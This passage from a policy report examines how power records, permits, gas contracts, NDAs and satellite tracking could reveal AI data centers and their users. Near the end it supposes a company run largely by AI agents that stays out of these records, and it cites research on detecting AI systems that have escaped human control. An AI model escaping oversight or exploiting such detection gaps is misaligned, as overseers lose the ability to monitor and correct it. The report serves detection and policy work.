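| Air permit | Location, and often the model and capacity of the generators | Usually before construction | The owner or operator of the generators |
| Gas pipeline contracts and filings | The volume of gas and where the pipeline delivers it | Often before the plant starts | The pipeline and the buyer of the gas |
| Equipment orders | Capacity and delivery dates | Months or years before delivery | The buyer, but not always the site |
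| EIA's generator survey | Location, capacity, fuel and expected start date | Up to five years ahead for a gas plant | The plant's operator and owners |

#### Air permits

Air permits are the best general substitute for a grid application. They can contain details that companies leave out of press releases. For example, permits for Crusoe's Goodnight campus list 13 turbines built from old Boeing 747 engines and 7 from another supplier. Sixteen of the projects in Thomas's list, totaling about 32 GW, had permits but were not yet under construction.

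Permits can overstate a site's computing capacity, as xAI's turbine count did, because developers install spare generators. The name on a permit may also be a contractor's. In Ohio, the pipeline company Williams is building gas plants for Meta, so a search for Meta's name could miss them. A regulator may also let temporary turbines start without a permit, as happened with xAI.

Ordinary data centers need air permits too, because most have diesel backup generators. Permits are therefore also useful for finding sites that use the grid, but they are hard to collect. The Department of Energy's *Backup Generator Data Integration* (2026), a letter from EIA's administrator to the White House, notes that the information is usually public but not available in one convenient place.

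To combine the files, EIA obtained emergency approval in February 2026 to collect generator permit data from 56 air permitting offices, covering the states, Washington, DC, and five territories. The approval ran until August 31, and EIA requested three more years in *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension* (2026). It estimated that each office would need about five hours to respond. EIA suspected that its existing list was missing several hundred to more than a thousand backup generators.

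This inventory could become one of the most useful public records of American data centers. EIA says in its letter that it may release the information in a form that identifies each respondent's data, unlike the answers to its proposed data center survey. Forty large diesel generators at one address would be a strong lead to a data center, though they could also belong to a hospital complex or a factory. But EIA wants the inventory to improve its survey of grid-connected power plants, so it might discard the off-grid generators that investigators would most want to see.

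#### Gas supplies

A large gas plant needs a pipeline. At the efficiency of xAI's larger turbines in Memphis, a 300 MW off-grid site would burn about 69,000 million Btu of gas a day. Interstate pipeline operators must post a quarterly list of customers with firm contracts, including the daily volume each has reserved. A new contract of that size, with a delivery point far from any known power plant or factory, would be worth investigating.

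The buyer on the list may be a gas trader or a power company rather than the data center. Pipelines that operate only within Texas don't have to post this federal list, and Texas has more planned on-site capacity than any other state. New pipelines are harder to hide because they cross other people's land and often need government approval. New Mexico blocked one that would have supplied Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle and OpenAI. The developers later switched from turbines to 2.45 GW of fuel cells.

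#### Equipment orders

Equipment orders can be the earliest sign of new on-site power. Crusoe ordered 10 turbines from GE Vernova in December 2024, 19 more in June 2025, and another 29 from the aircraft company Boom Supersonic in December 2025. The Boom order alone is for 1.21 GW, with the first deliveries due in 2027. The public knows about such orders mostly because manufacturers advertise them or have to disclose them to investors.

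An order may not reveal where the equipment will go. Thomas expected some of Crusoe's turbines to go to Abilene "or other sites". In May 2026, the cloud company Nebius agreed to use 328 MW of Bloom Energy fuel cells at an American site it did not name. Thomas thinks they will probably go to Vineland, New Jersey, where Nebius has had trouble getting an air permit for gas engines.

A government could learn much more by asking manufacturers for their delivery records. Thomas found that five companies (Caterpillar, GE Vernova, Bloom, Jenbacher and ProEnergy) supply 94% of the on-site capacity whose equipment could be identified, so five requests would cover most of the market. The main gap would be used equipment, such as the turbines Fermi America bought from an industrial company in New Jersey for its campus in Texas.

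#### EIA's generator survey

The best public list of American power plants leaves out off-grid ones. Under EIA's instructions for Form EIA-860, a plant of at least 1 MW must report only if its generators, or the facility that contains them, connect to the grid and can draw power from it or deliver power to it. The same condition applies to planned plants, and a gas plant that meets it must start reporting once its expected start date is within five years.

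The form works well for sites with a small connection. In the earlier example, the operator would have to report all 260 MW of its engines because the site has a 40 MW grid link, even though the engines never export power. The report would include the plant's coordinates, its connection voltage, the pipelines that supply it and a code for its main line of business. That code could distinguish a data center's own plant from one that sells electricity.

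These details take months to reach the public. Operators file in January and February, and EIA (2026) released the first version of its 2025 data on June 9, 2026. A monthly form gives faster updates on generators due to start within a year. Another form collects actual output and fuel use from a sample of plants, according to EIA's *Supporting Statement for Electric Power Surveys* (2026). If the example site were in that sample, an observer could see how much power its engines had produced.

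A developer could try to avoid all this by keeping the engines electrically separate from the part of the campus that uses the grid. The engines might still count, depending on what EIA considers a single facility. Monarch's case is simpler because without a grid connection, its operator would not have to file the form, even though its 2 GW of engines would make it one of the larger power plants in the country.

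## Who stands behind an application

Air permits, gas contracts and applications for grid power all name a company, but that company may exist only to hold one project. There can be up to six parties between that company and the work the chips do, or fewer if one company fills several roles.

| Party | Role | Power record most likely to name it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Signs for the electricity | The utility's application, contract and bills |
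| Parent company | Owns the applicant and may guarantee its debts | The utility's credit file, usually confidential |
| Owner of the land and building | Holds or leases out the site | Proof of site control |
| Data center operator | Runs the power and cooling systems | NERC's planned register |
| Tenant | Owns or leases the chips | Occasionally a contract that the applicant shows to prove demand |
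| Customer | Decides what the chips run | None that requires it |

A utility mainly needs to know whether the customer will pay and how the load will behave. It judges the first from the applicant's finances and its parent's guarantee, and the second from the operator's engineering data. Neither judgment depends much on who rents the chips. If a cloud provider rents 100,000 accelerators to one AI developer in March and to another in June, the meter, the peak demand and the company paying the bill can all stay the same.

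Developers may also arrange power before they have a tenant, as Joule did in Utah. If such a developer applies to a utility, the utility might have no reason to ask for the tenant's name later.

Power records are more useful when an AI company builds for itself, because the parent, the tenant and the customer are then probably the same company. An investigator only has to trace the applicant to its parent, though even that can be hard, as it was with Meta's campus in Louisiana.

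### Tracing Meta to Richland Parish

Richland Parish, the equivalent of a county, is a farming area of about 20,000 people in northeast Louisiana. *The behind-the-scenes story of how Meta's $10 billion data center* (Riegel, 2025) reconstructs the deal there from interviews with 12 people involved. Meta executives met the utility, Entergy Louisiana, in January 2024 and the governor, Jeff Landry, in early February. Landry knew the company was Meta, but its representatives did not tell the speaker of the state House or the acting head of the economic development agency, who were both at the meeting.

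The project company, Laidley LLC, came next. It became a Delaware company on March 15, 2024, and registered in Louisiana on July 24, according to the Alliance for Affordable Energy and Union of Concerned Scientists' *Peremptory Exception and Motion to Declare Laidley, LLC and Meta Platforms, LLC* (2025). The nonprofits later opposed Entergy's plans to serve the site.

That spring, the legislature rewrote a bill on rural broadband to give data centers a tax rebate. Riegel reports that the House speaker told the bill's sponsor he could not explain the change. Landry signed the bill in June. Most lawmakers had therefore voted on the rebate without knowing which company had asked for it.

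Power Magazine's *Entergy Louisiana Eyes 2.2 GW of New Gas-Fired Generation* reports that Laidley asked parish officials in July to consider Project Sucre, a data center campus worth at least $5 billion that would employ at least 300 people. Over the summer, Laidley also applied for a water quality certification to clear and grade more than 2,250 acres near the village of Holly Ridge.

The power application followed on October 30, when Entergy asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, to approve three gas plants with a combined capacity of 2,262 MW, two of them beside a single new customer's site. Entergy blacked out the customer's name in the public version. In November, Floodlight's *Huge gas plant eyed to power mystery $5B Louisiana data center* described the plants, the land and the expected jobs but could not identify the company.

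Entergy's application described an investment of at least $5 billion and 300 to 500 jobs at Holly Ridge. These details matched Laidley's request to the parish, so an outsider with both documents could have identified Laidley as the project company. But neither document linked Laidley to Meta. On November 19, Axios' *Meta planning big data center in Louisiana* (2024) cited a source with direct knowledge who identified Laidley as a Meta entity and Meta as Entergy's unnamed customer. One of the state's utility commissioners then confirmed this to a local newspaper, according to E&E News' *Meta goes all in on gas to power a mega data center*.

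The table gives the date on which each link in the chain appeared, including later changes.

| Date | What appeared | Record or source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Laidley, the site and the plan for a data center | Laidley's request to the parish |
| October 30, 2024 | 2,262 MW of gas plants for an unnamed customer | Entergy's application |
| November 19, 2024 | Meta as the company behind Laidley | An anonymous source |
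| December 4, 2024 | Official confirmation | Announcement by Meta and the state |
| September 5, 2025 | A joint venture as future owner, with Meta as occupant | Press report on the financing |
| October 16, 2025 | Beignet Investor LLC as Laidley's new parent | A credit rating for its bonds |
| March 25, 2026 | A second application, for "a new customer" | Entergy's legal notice |
| March 27, 2026 | Meta as that customer | Announcement of the deal with Entergy |

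The public learned Meta's name 20 days after Entergy applied, but more than nine months after the governor learned it. Without the leak, the public would have waited only another 15 days, because Meta was ready to announce the project. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana as Site* presented the project as a triumph for the state. A company that wanted to stay hidden would not hold a ceremony with the governor, so the short delay in this case is weak evidence of how long a determined builder could remain anonymous.

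### What the regulator could find out

The regulator's file still contained little information after the announcement. In March 2025, the two nonprofits asked the commission to make Laidley and Meta parties to the case, which would have exposed both companies to questions. Entergy had admitted that it had no studies supporting the amount of power Laidley wanted. It had also refused to give Laidley's headquarters address or name its officers and directors.

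An administrative law judge denied the request on April 4, in a ruling attached to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review*. The judge found that the commission could decide on Entergy's power plants without the customer in the case. Entergy had argued that the commission lacked authority to force an unregulated company to take part. The nonprofits weakened their position by admitting that they had not tried to subpoena or depose either company.

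A footnote to the ruling shows how uncertain the official record was four months after the governor's ceremony, when the parties were still unsure which Meta company they were discussing. Entergy's testimony listed Meta as Laidley's parent, but Entergy had not filed an updated version, so the judge assumed the information was public because other papers in the case mentioned it. The judge also noticed that the nonprofits had asked for "Meta Platforms, LLC", a company that did not seem to appear in the state registrations they had attached.

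The amount of power was secret too. In the public version of *Direct Testimony of Catherine Kunkel*, an expert's statement for the nonprofits, the data center's estimated megawatts are blacked out. But the size of the gas plants was public, because the commission had to approve specific plants, and that revealed the rough scale of the demand.

### The owner changes and the application stays the same

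The commission approved the plants on August 20, 2025. Beignet Investor LLC registered in Delaware the same day. By October, Beignet owned Laidley, according to the two nonprofits' *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement* (2026). The investment firm Blue Owl Capital held 80% of the venture and Meta held 20%. Meta now rents the data center under a series of four-year leases, while Laidley is still the only company to have signed the power contract.

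The name on the contract stayed the same after Laidley's parent company changed. An official who relied on the application would still have recorded Meta as the parent, when it had become a tenant with a minority stake. As Laidley's parent, Meta had guaranteed some of its obligations to Entergy, and the nonprofits objected mainly because they doubted that the guarantee still protected other customers. Even the expert testimony that the Alliance for Affordable Energy and Union of Concerned Scientists (2026) filed in July still described Meta as Laidley's ultimate parent.

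The financing revealed who was behind the project, which the power contract did not. Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported on September 5 that a joint venture would own the buildings and Meta would occupy them. The nonprofits learned who owned Laidley from S&P's credit rating of Beignet's $27.3 billion of debt.

Lenders have a strong reason to ask about the tenant, since its rent repays them. For a large rented site, bond documents may therefore show more of the companies behind the project than any power record does. But these documents exist only when someone borrows from outside investors, so a company with enough cash to build for itself can avoid them.

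The sequence began again in 2026 with a second project company, Evest LLC, which Meta wholly owns. Entergy Louisiana's *Filing notice* (2026) mentioned only a new customer with a planned facility in northeast Louisiana. Two days after the filing, Blum (2026) reported in *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus* that Meta was the customer and that its Louisiana complex would have ten gas plants in total.

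The public version of the July testimony omits Evest's peak demand and the chart of its growth, but gives September 2031 as the date for reaching full contracted demand. It also lists seven new gas plants of 754 MW each, 5,278 MW in total. If the data center used about that much power, it could hold around 2.1 million Rubin chips by the earlier arithmetic. The real figure may be lower because a utility needs spare plants, or higher if existing plants also contribute.

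### When one company builds and another uses the chips

Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, is part of Project Rainier, which Amazon's cloud business is deploying for Anthropic, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. Amazon is building the site that the utility supplies, so even fully tracing the applicant to its parent company would probably lead only to Amazon. Outsiders know about Anthropic's role because the companies have been open about it.

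Anthropic also rents chips from SpaceX in Memphis, where the utility's customer is an xAI subsidiary. Anthropic's name is probably on neither utility's customer list, although the company uses a large amount of computing at both sites. A regulator would need the cloud contracts to add up one AI developer's capacity. These contracts can change much faster than a grid connection, and several developers may share a building.

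### Confidentiality agreements

Local officials often know about a data center well before the public does, because the developer needs land, water, zoning and tax relief. Many developers ask the officials to sign nondisclosure agreements first.

The best count of localities' agreements with data center companies comes from Virginia, where Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and a student, Viktor Newby, sent records requests to every locality with an existing or proposed data center. The University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury* reports that 25 of 31 had at least one agreement. Fredericksburg Free Press' *UMW's Bonds to receive award from Virginia Coalition for Open Government* (2026) gives 31 of 35, which may include later replies. By either count, more than four-fifths of the localities had signed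 one.

Uphaus reports in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* that the agreements often cover the size of the development and its demand for energy and water, and sometimes the company's name. The signatories around Fredericksburg included Amazon, DataBank and CloudHQ. The last two build data centers for other companies to use, so releasing their names would still leave the tenants unknown.

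Water contracts can be as closely guarded as power contracts. After Google bought 312 acres in Botetourt County, Virginia, a local newspaper asked for the water authority's two agreements to supply the site. WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026) reported that the authority blacked out the amount of water. That number would have given an investigator some indication of how much heat the site has to remove.

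Other states have less complete counts. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026) reports that agreements concealed four of the state's seven major data center projects, and that some officials knew of projects more than a year in advance. Type Investigations' *A muzzle on elected officials* (2026) found that at least 50 public officials in Louisiana have signed agreements with the economic development agency since Landry took office. No elected official had signed one with the agency in the previous governor's last four years. The Louisiana figure covers secrecy about economic development in general, not just data centers.

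Landry signed one of his own with Laidley on April 23, 2024. WRKF's *Gov. Jeff Landry personally signed an NDA with Meta* (2026) describes the terms:

- The agreement's own existence is confidential, and so is the fact that the two sides are talking.
- Neither side may make a public statement about the relationship without the other's written approval.
- If the law requires a disclosure, the side making it must try to limit it and seek a court order to prevent it.
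- The duties last for five years after the relationship ends, and indefinitely for trade secrets.

The first term matters because the existence of an agreement is a clue on its own. If a rural county admits it has signed one with an unknown Delaware company, reporters can start checking land sales. In this case, the agreement's text became public in July 2026, more than two years after Landry signed it.

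### Why companies want secrecy

One reason for a buyer to hide its identity is the price of land. Meta wanted parcels next to the state-owned tract in Richland Parish that still belonged to a local family, and a seller who knows that the buyer is one of the world's richest companies can ask for more. This concern is reasonable, but it ends once the buyer has the land, so it does not explain an agreement that runs for years afterwards.

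Competition is a longer-lasting reason for secrecy. The Minnesota House of Representatives reported that proponents told lawmakers the agreements protect trade secrets and competitive advantages. A rival who knew the size and opening date of an AI campus could estimate when its owner would be able to train a larger model. States also compete with each other. Louisiana officials studied the tax laws of competing states and had their own reasons to keep the offer quiet.

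Companies also cite security, since a detailed plan of a site's substations and cooling systems could help a saboteur. That is a good reason to withhold engineering drawings, but a weaker reason to withhold the owner's name, which Meta and others sometimes choose to announce themselves.

Steven Procopio, who heads a nonpartisan Louisiana watchdog group, told WRKF that such agreements can serve a legitimate purpose but should be the exception. Louisiana law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets from people who request records. The agreements also restrict what officials may say.

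### State attempts to restrict the agreements

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states have introduced bills to stop agencies and local governments from signing these agreements for large data centers. *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026) reports that only Delaware's legislature had passed a data center transparency measure by August 21, 2026, and attributes the slow progress to opposition from business groups.

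Minnesota's bill to limit local governments' use of nondisclosure agreements covers local staff and consultants as well as elected officials. The League of Minnesota Cities reports in *Lawmakers Consider Limits on Local Government Use of Nondisclosure Agreements* that the bill passed a House committee in March with support from both parties. Residents of Farmington, Minnesota, had learned of one project only when an application reached the city council.

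The sponsor of a North Dakota bill for such a ban proposed an amendment in September to allow agreements about information that state law already makes confidential, the North Dakota Monitor (2026) reported. The governor still thought the bill was unnecessary. With a similar exception, a state that protects customers' power data by statute, as Texas does, could ban the agreements and still keep a project's megawatts secret.

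These bills also apply to public bodies, while most of the records in this report belong to private utilities. A ban would let a mayor talk about a project, but it would not unseal the utility's contract or the answers to a federal survey. The advocacy group Public Citizen proposes also requiring developers to report all their past and current data center deals covered by such agreements. This would help investigators more than a ban alone, because they would no longer have to send a request to every county.

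### How Epoch AI finds data centers

Outside researchers have to combine many weak sources. The most complete free database built this way is the Frontier Data Centers Hub, which Epoch AI launched in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* defines an AI data center as one or more nearby buildings with specialized AI hardware and a common hardware owner or facility operator. Buildings less than about 10 km apart usually count as nearby.

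Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers first find sites through news, satellite images and their own earlier work. They then study each site using commercial satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and use models to estimate its power capacity, computing capacity and cost.

Cooling equipment is especially useful in the images, because nearly all the electricity that enters the computers leaves as heat. TechSpot reported that Epoch estimated a demand of about 691 MW for Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio. According to the same report, Epoch's researchers also use land-use maps and gas turbine permits, so a site with its own power plant can leave more evidence than one that relies on the grid.

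Epoch then converts power into computing capacity. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch analysis, most estimates combine a site's peak power with the efficiency of the chips its owner is most likely to use. Google, for example, mostly runs its own processors. xAI disclosed the types and numbers of chips at Colossus 1 and 2, so Epoch is more confident in those figures.

An analyst with a perfect power estimate could still be far off about a site's computing capacity after guessing the wrong chip generation, because newer chips do much more computing per megawatt. Knowing the owner helps a lot, since it suggests which chips to expect and when they arrived.

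Disagreements between trackers also call for caution. Data Center Richness notes that Epoch expected the New Carlisle campus to be the first to reach 1 GW of computing equipment, while the research firm SemiAnalysis placed it fourth. The two trackers thus disagree about construction schedules at some of the most closely watched sites in the world. Outsiders would find it hard to settle the disagreement because SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies. Epoch publishes its method, but without detailed instructions for interpreting the images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

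Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the hub covered 13 large American sites at launch. Together they had the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s, roughly 15% of the computing that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. The later figures that Koopmanschap and Barten used gave about the same share, so Epoch's coverage had roughly kept pace with the industry's growth. Much of the computing without a known address is probably in ordinary cloud facilities and in other countries, rather than in secret American campuses.

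The discovery step most limits the search for hidden sites. If officials have signed agreements and the permits name only an unknown company, there may be no news to start from. Satellite images could still reveal a large building with rows of chillers, and a turbine permit might give its approximate power. Epoch's researchers would then face the same problem reporters had with Laidley, and they would probably need a loan document, a company announcement or an insider willing to talk to solve it.

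## What the records together would reveal about five kinds of builder

Officials can read files that Epoch's researchers never see, but each office receives only some of them. The table shows the main power records as of December 2026.

| Record | Minimum size | Who files | Main facts | Who sees a site's details | Names the end user? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas large-load law | 75 MW | Customers, through their utility | Site control, similar requests in Texas, backup generation | Utility, ERCOT, PUCT | Only if ERCOT asks for a contract, which may stop at the building's operator | In force |
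| Texas governor's audit | 25 MW | Developers of sites not yet switched on | Ownership, on-site generation, power and water use | ERCOT, PUCT | No | Reports due December 10 |
| PJM forecast | 50 MW | Utilities | Customer or facility owner, location, demand, contract status | Utility, PJM | No | In use |
| PJM registry | 50 MW | Utilities | Location, service area, own power supply | Probably utility and PJM | No | Approved by FERC |
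| FERC's large-load orders | 50 MW suggested | Mostly utilities | Load data, similar requests | Grid operators | No | Operators replied in November |
| NERC register | 50 MW, at 100 kV or above | Owners and operators of computing sites | Company names, engineering data | NERC and grid operators; company names probably public | Only if it owns or operates the site | Awaiting FERC's decision |
| EIA data center survey | 1 MW of computing equipment | Data centers | Annual energy use, site characteristics | EIA | Questions not yet public | Open for comment until January 26 |
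| Changes to Form EIA-861 | Not settled | Utilities | Data on computing loads | Not settled | Unlikely | Signed into law December 3 |

The five builders below are hypothetical. Those that need a grid connection apply to a utility in PJM's territory in January 2027, sign a contract a year later and start their machines in January 2029. The dates also assume that FERC approves NERC's register as drafted and that EIA makes its survey mandatory.

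### A large technology company with a 500 MW grid site

This site could hold about 200,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips. The utility would know its location and size in megawatts from January 2027, though perhaps only under a project company's name. It would probably learn the parent company's name by January 2028, when it asks for a financial guarantee. PJM should receive the details from the utility by September 2028.

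Federal agencies would find out later. NERC, which answers to FERC, would register the owner and operator around the time the machines start. EIA would receive the first full year of energy-use data in 2030. FERC could probably get PJM's file sooner, but only if it knew to ask for it.

The public might learn about the site before either agency does. Epoch AI can spot newly cleared land in free satellite images, and it recognizes data centers by their cooling units, rows of backup generators and substations. Its map could therefore show the site during construction in 2028, with a rough estimate of its size.

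The records could still leave the end user uncertain. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes an operating site with 237 MW of computing equipment, equivalent to about 199,000 H100s. Epoch lists Google as the owner of the chips but marks its identification of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative".

### An AI company that leases a whole building

Suppose the building uses 100 MW. The utility would know the operator from the application. It might also learn that the building has a tenant, since FirstEnergy gives projects credit for having one, but it would learn the tenant's name only if the operator showed it the lease.

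NERC would register the operator in early 2029, but probably not the tenant. The operator would report to EIA in 2030. Even if EIA's form included a question about tenants, the confidentiality law would stop EIA from passing the answer to a regulator.

The public might learn the tenant's name as soon as the two companies sign the lease, or never. The most likely sources are lenders' documents and company announcements. A tenant that wants to impress investors has a reason to announce the deal, so the tenants that stay unknown are disproportionately those that prefer not to be named.

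### A firm with five separate 40 MW sites

The five sites together use 200 MW, enough for 80,000 Rubin chips, but each is below the 50 MW threshold for PJM's records and NERC's register. If a different utility serves each site, each utility would see one mid-sized customer in January 2027 and might have no reason to ask about the others.

EIA's survey would cover all five sites, so EIA would be the only federal agency able to add up their capacity. It would get the figures in 2030, possibly from five companies with unrelated names. Location would also matter, because MISO's proposed threshold of 25 MW of computing equipment would probably cover each site in its region.

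A member of the public might find a permit for diesel generators in one county and never connect it to the other four. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can miss data centers below 100 MW, and that together these could account for a significant amount of AI computing.

Splitting the machines across five sites makes it harder to train one model on all of them, because the sites have to communicate over long-distance links. Koopmanschap and Barten expect training methods that need less communication to reduce this difficulty. The firm may not need those methods, because each 40 MW site is large enough for a frontier training run on its own.

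### An off-grid 300 MW gas site

The electric utility would learn nothing about this site, and PJM and NERC would have no entry for it. The state's air regulator would probably be the first to know, when the power developer applies for a permit before construction. In a state that posts applications online, the public would learn the location and generating capacity at about the same time.

Federal energy agencies could be the last to learn about the site, because EIA can't send it a form until another record, such as a pipeline's public customer list, reveals it. In the worst case, the builder starts by running temporary turbines without a permit, as xAI did, and the first evidence is a photograph of the turbines.

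The permit might name only a power company, so an investigator would still need a contract or an insider to find out whose chips were at the site.

### A company run largely by AI agents

Software agents do most of the last builder's work and make most of its decisions. It rents 2,000 Rubin chips from a cloud provider instead of building anything itself. Those chips need about 5 MW, or 1% of the power of a 500 MW site.

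This company never appears in the power records because it never requests power. The cloud provider applied for the connection years earlier and pays the bill. The utility, the federal agencies and the public would never learn about the company from these records.

The evidence is in the cloud provider's accounts. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control. They concluded that the best place to look is the network traffic to the few cloud providers that run the strongest models, because a capable agent has to send its reasoning through them. But many of the most revealing records, such as internal usage logs, are private. Public procurement records and regulatory filings are easier to collect, but Bollinger and colleagues rate them only moderately useful.

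Even if the company left the cloud and bought its own machines, it would show up in the power records only if it grew. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container and draw about 100 kilowatts. That is a tenth of EIA's threshold, and millions of ordinary businesses each draw a similar amount.

#### Why no form shows who is in charge

If the company did apply for a grid connection, it would give a legal name, an address, a contact and a signature, all of which could be genuine. The forms don't record who chose the site, so a human director who signs whatever the agents prepare would leave the same paperwork as one who made every decision.

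Adding a question about human control wouldn't solve this, because even an honest director might get the answer wrong. The experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed described operators who review an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give up. Finding out who directs such a company would take internal evidence, such as how often people reject the agents' proposals and whether they could still stop the agents from spending money.

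### A measure of how much the records identify

A simple formula helps to compare what different observers know:

share of capacity identified = share in scope × share correctly reported × share with a named end user

Each share is a fraction of the megawatts that passed the previous step, so large sites count for more than small ones.

The regulator here is someone who can read NERC's register and the utilities' files and also follows the news. NERC estimated that its thresholds would cover 86% of data center load, which can stand in for the regulator's share in scope. For the public, the share in scope can be the coverage of Epoch AI's map, which has grown well beyond the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten used. Epoch estimates that the map included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch also thinks that about 80%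 of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and this figure stands in for correct reporting in the public's case.

The other inputs are guesses, and the results are only illustrative:

| Observer | In scope | Correctly reported | Named end user | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 86% | 90% | 60% | 46% |
| Public | 46% | 80% | 60% | 22% |

Given Epoch's confidence interval alone, the public's result could be anywhere from 14% to 38%. Epoch's figure also covers the whole world, while NERC's covers American data centers of every kind, so the gap between the two rows is only approximate.

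The formula is more useful for comparing reforms. If the regulator's files covered every site, the result would rise from 46% to 54%. Perfect reporting would raise it to 52%. Naming every end user would raise it to 77%, because the share with named end users is the lowest of the three in this example. If only a third of the capacity were reported, similar to the share of data centers that reported in the EU's first round, the result would fall to 17%. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting doesn't replace outside verification, and a builder that wants to hide has a reason to misreport.

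The formula describes average capacity, most of which belongs to companies that aren't hiding, so a result of 77% would not mean a 77% chance of finding a hidden site. A secret builder would choose a site that fails one of the three steps.

### What power data adds to other ways of finding data centers

Researchers who study international limits on AI have tried to work out how inspectors would find data centers that a country or company had not declared, and most start with chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would rely mainly on several years of chip sales records from manufacturers and distributors, and would let international inspectors check samples of those records.

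Sales records leave 4.5 million chips that Epoch could not match to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten place 1.12 million of them in China and attribute 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect further work to trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million. That number is an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

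Governments with full access to the records might do much better. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a US-China agreement called Plan A. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, using customer records and the visibility of large sites. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a related estimate that a Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

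Applying that range to the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count gives between 20,000 and 283,000 chips, which would need about 34 to 475 MW at the rate for 2023-era chips. A single site using 475 MW would be one of a utility's largest customers. The same chips spread over nearly fifty 10 MW sites would be much harder to notice.

Power data can supply the missing locations and narrow the search. Pilz and Heim, whom Koopmanschap and Barten cite, estimated that between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers worldwide were larger than 0.1 MW in 2023, but that only 335 to 1,325 of them exceeded 10 MW. Inspectors could realistically visit every suspicious site above 10 MW, but not every one above 0.1 MW.

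Satellite images and power records can also miss different sites. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon data center can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling equipment outside. Its electricity use would still be unusual for a building of its size. As an illustration, if satellite analysts miss 20% of sites and power analysts miss 30%, and their errors are unrelated, only 6% of sites will escape both. An off-grid builder avoids the power check completely.

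Foreign governments would find power data harder to get than satellite images, because they would need a utility's help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests they might obtain grid data through espionage. An American regulator looking for domestic sites could require utilities to provide the data.

Insiders can report facts that a meter can't record, including who uses the chips and for what. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count whistleblower programs as one of six main layers of verification and treat satellite images and open sources as supplements. They like the programs' simplicity and precedents but consider their effectiveness uncertain, because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. A site run mostly by AI agents would presumably have fewer people who could report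 it.

Baker and colleagues also propose a more ambitious use of power data, in which inspectors would put secure sensors, such as power meters, inside known data centers and check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. That could expose a secret training run at a declared site, whereas a utility's meter at the property line shows only total demand.

Even together, these methods may miss a determined builder. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, which would draw roughly 10 to 100 MW. They also note that inspectors who track every new chip from the factory need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement begins.

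### Proposals for wider disclosure

**Naming the end user** would improve the illustrative measure most, but the main federal proposals leave it out. The list of facts that Senators Warren and Hawley wanted doesn't include tenants. Maksimov wants Congress to make AI data centers report training separately from serving users, which would show what the machines do but not which customer they do it for. A workable rule might require the operator to name any customer that controls more than 10 MW of accelerators for over a month. Utilities couldn't supply these names because they often don't know who the customers are.

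Companies would object that a list of customers and megawatts is a trade secret. Maksimov says EIA can address concerns about data protection by anonymizing and combining the figures before publishing them. This works for energy statistics, but it would hide who the customers are, which is what this rule would be meant to reveal. A better compromise would give regulators the names immediately and publish them a year later. This would keep the company's training schedule private, but the public would lose the early warning.

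**Adding up one owner's sites** would put the firm with five 40 MW buildings over a 50 MW threshold, since it controls 200 MW in total. The rule would need to count leased capacity as well as owned capacity. Otherwise, most of the Louisiana campus would have dropped out of Meta's total when the company went from owner to tenant there.

Reporting would cost companies of this size very little compared with construction. EIA's estimates for its own survey imply about $830 per response, or roughly $4,150 for five, while the five data centers would cost about $6 billion at Epoch AI's typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt. Enforcement is a harder problem than cost, because a regulator that receives five unfamiliar names has to discover that they share a parent company.

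**Counting computing capacity instead of grid demand** would cover the off-grid site and keep pace with better chips. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten list set limits this way. *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre, would require a license above 10^18 operations per second and prohibit anything above 10^20. At 16-bit precision, those limits correspond to about 250 and 25,000 Rubin chips, or 0.6 and 63 MW. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, sets both limits ten times lower. A grid rule that starts at 75 MW would miss some sites that either proposal would prohibit.

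Operators could easily falsify a declared chip count, so regulators would need a way to check it. Rodriguez and Cox, describing Plan A, report that verification hardware might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. For a 500 MW site costing $15 billion, that is $15 million to $150 million. Comparing the declaration with the site's electricity bill would be cheaper. A site with 100,000 declared Rubin chips should draw no more than about 250 MW, so a meter reading of 400 MW would justify a visit.

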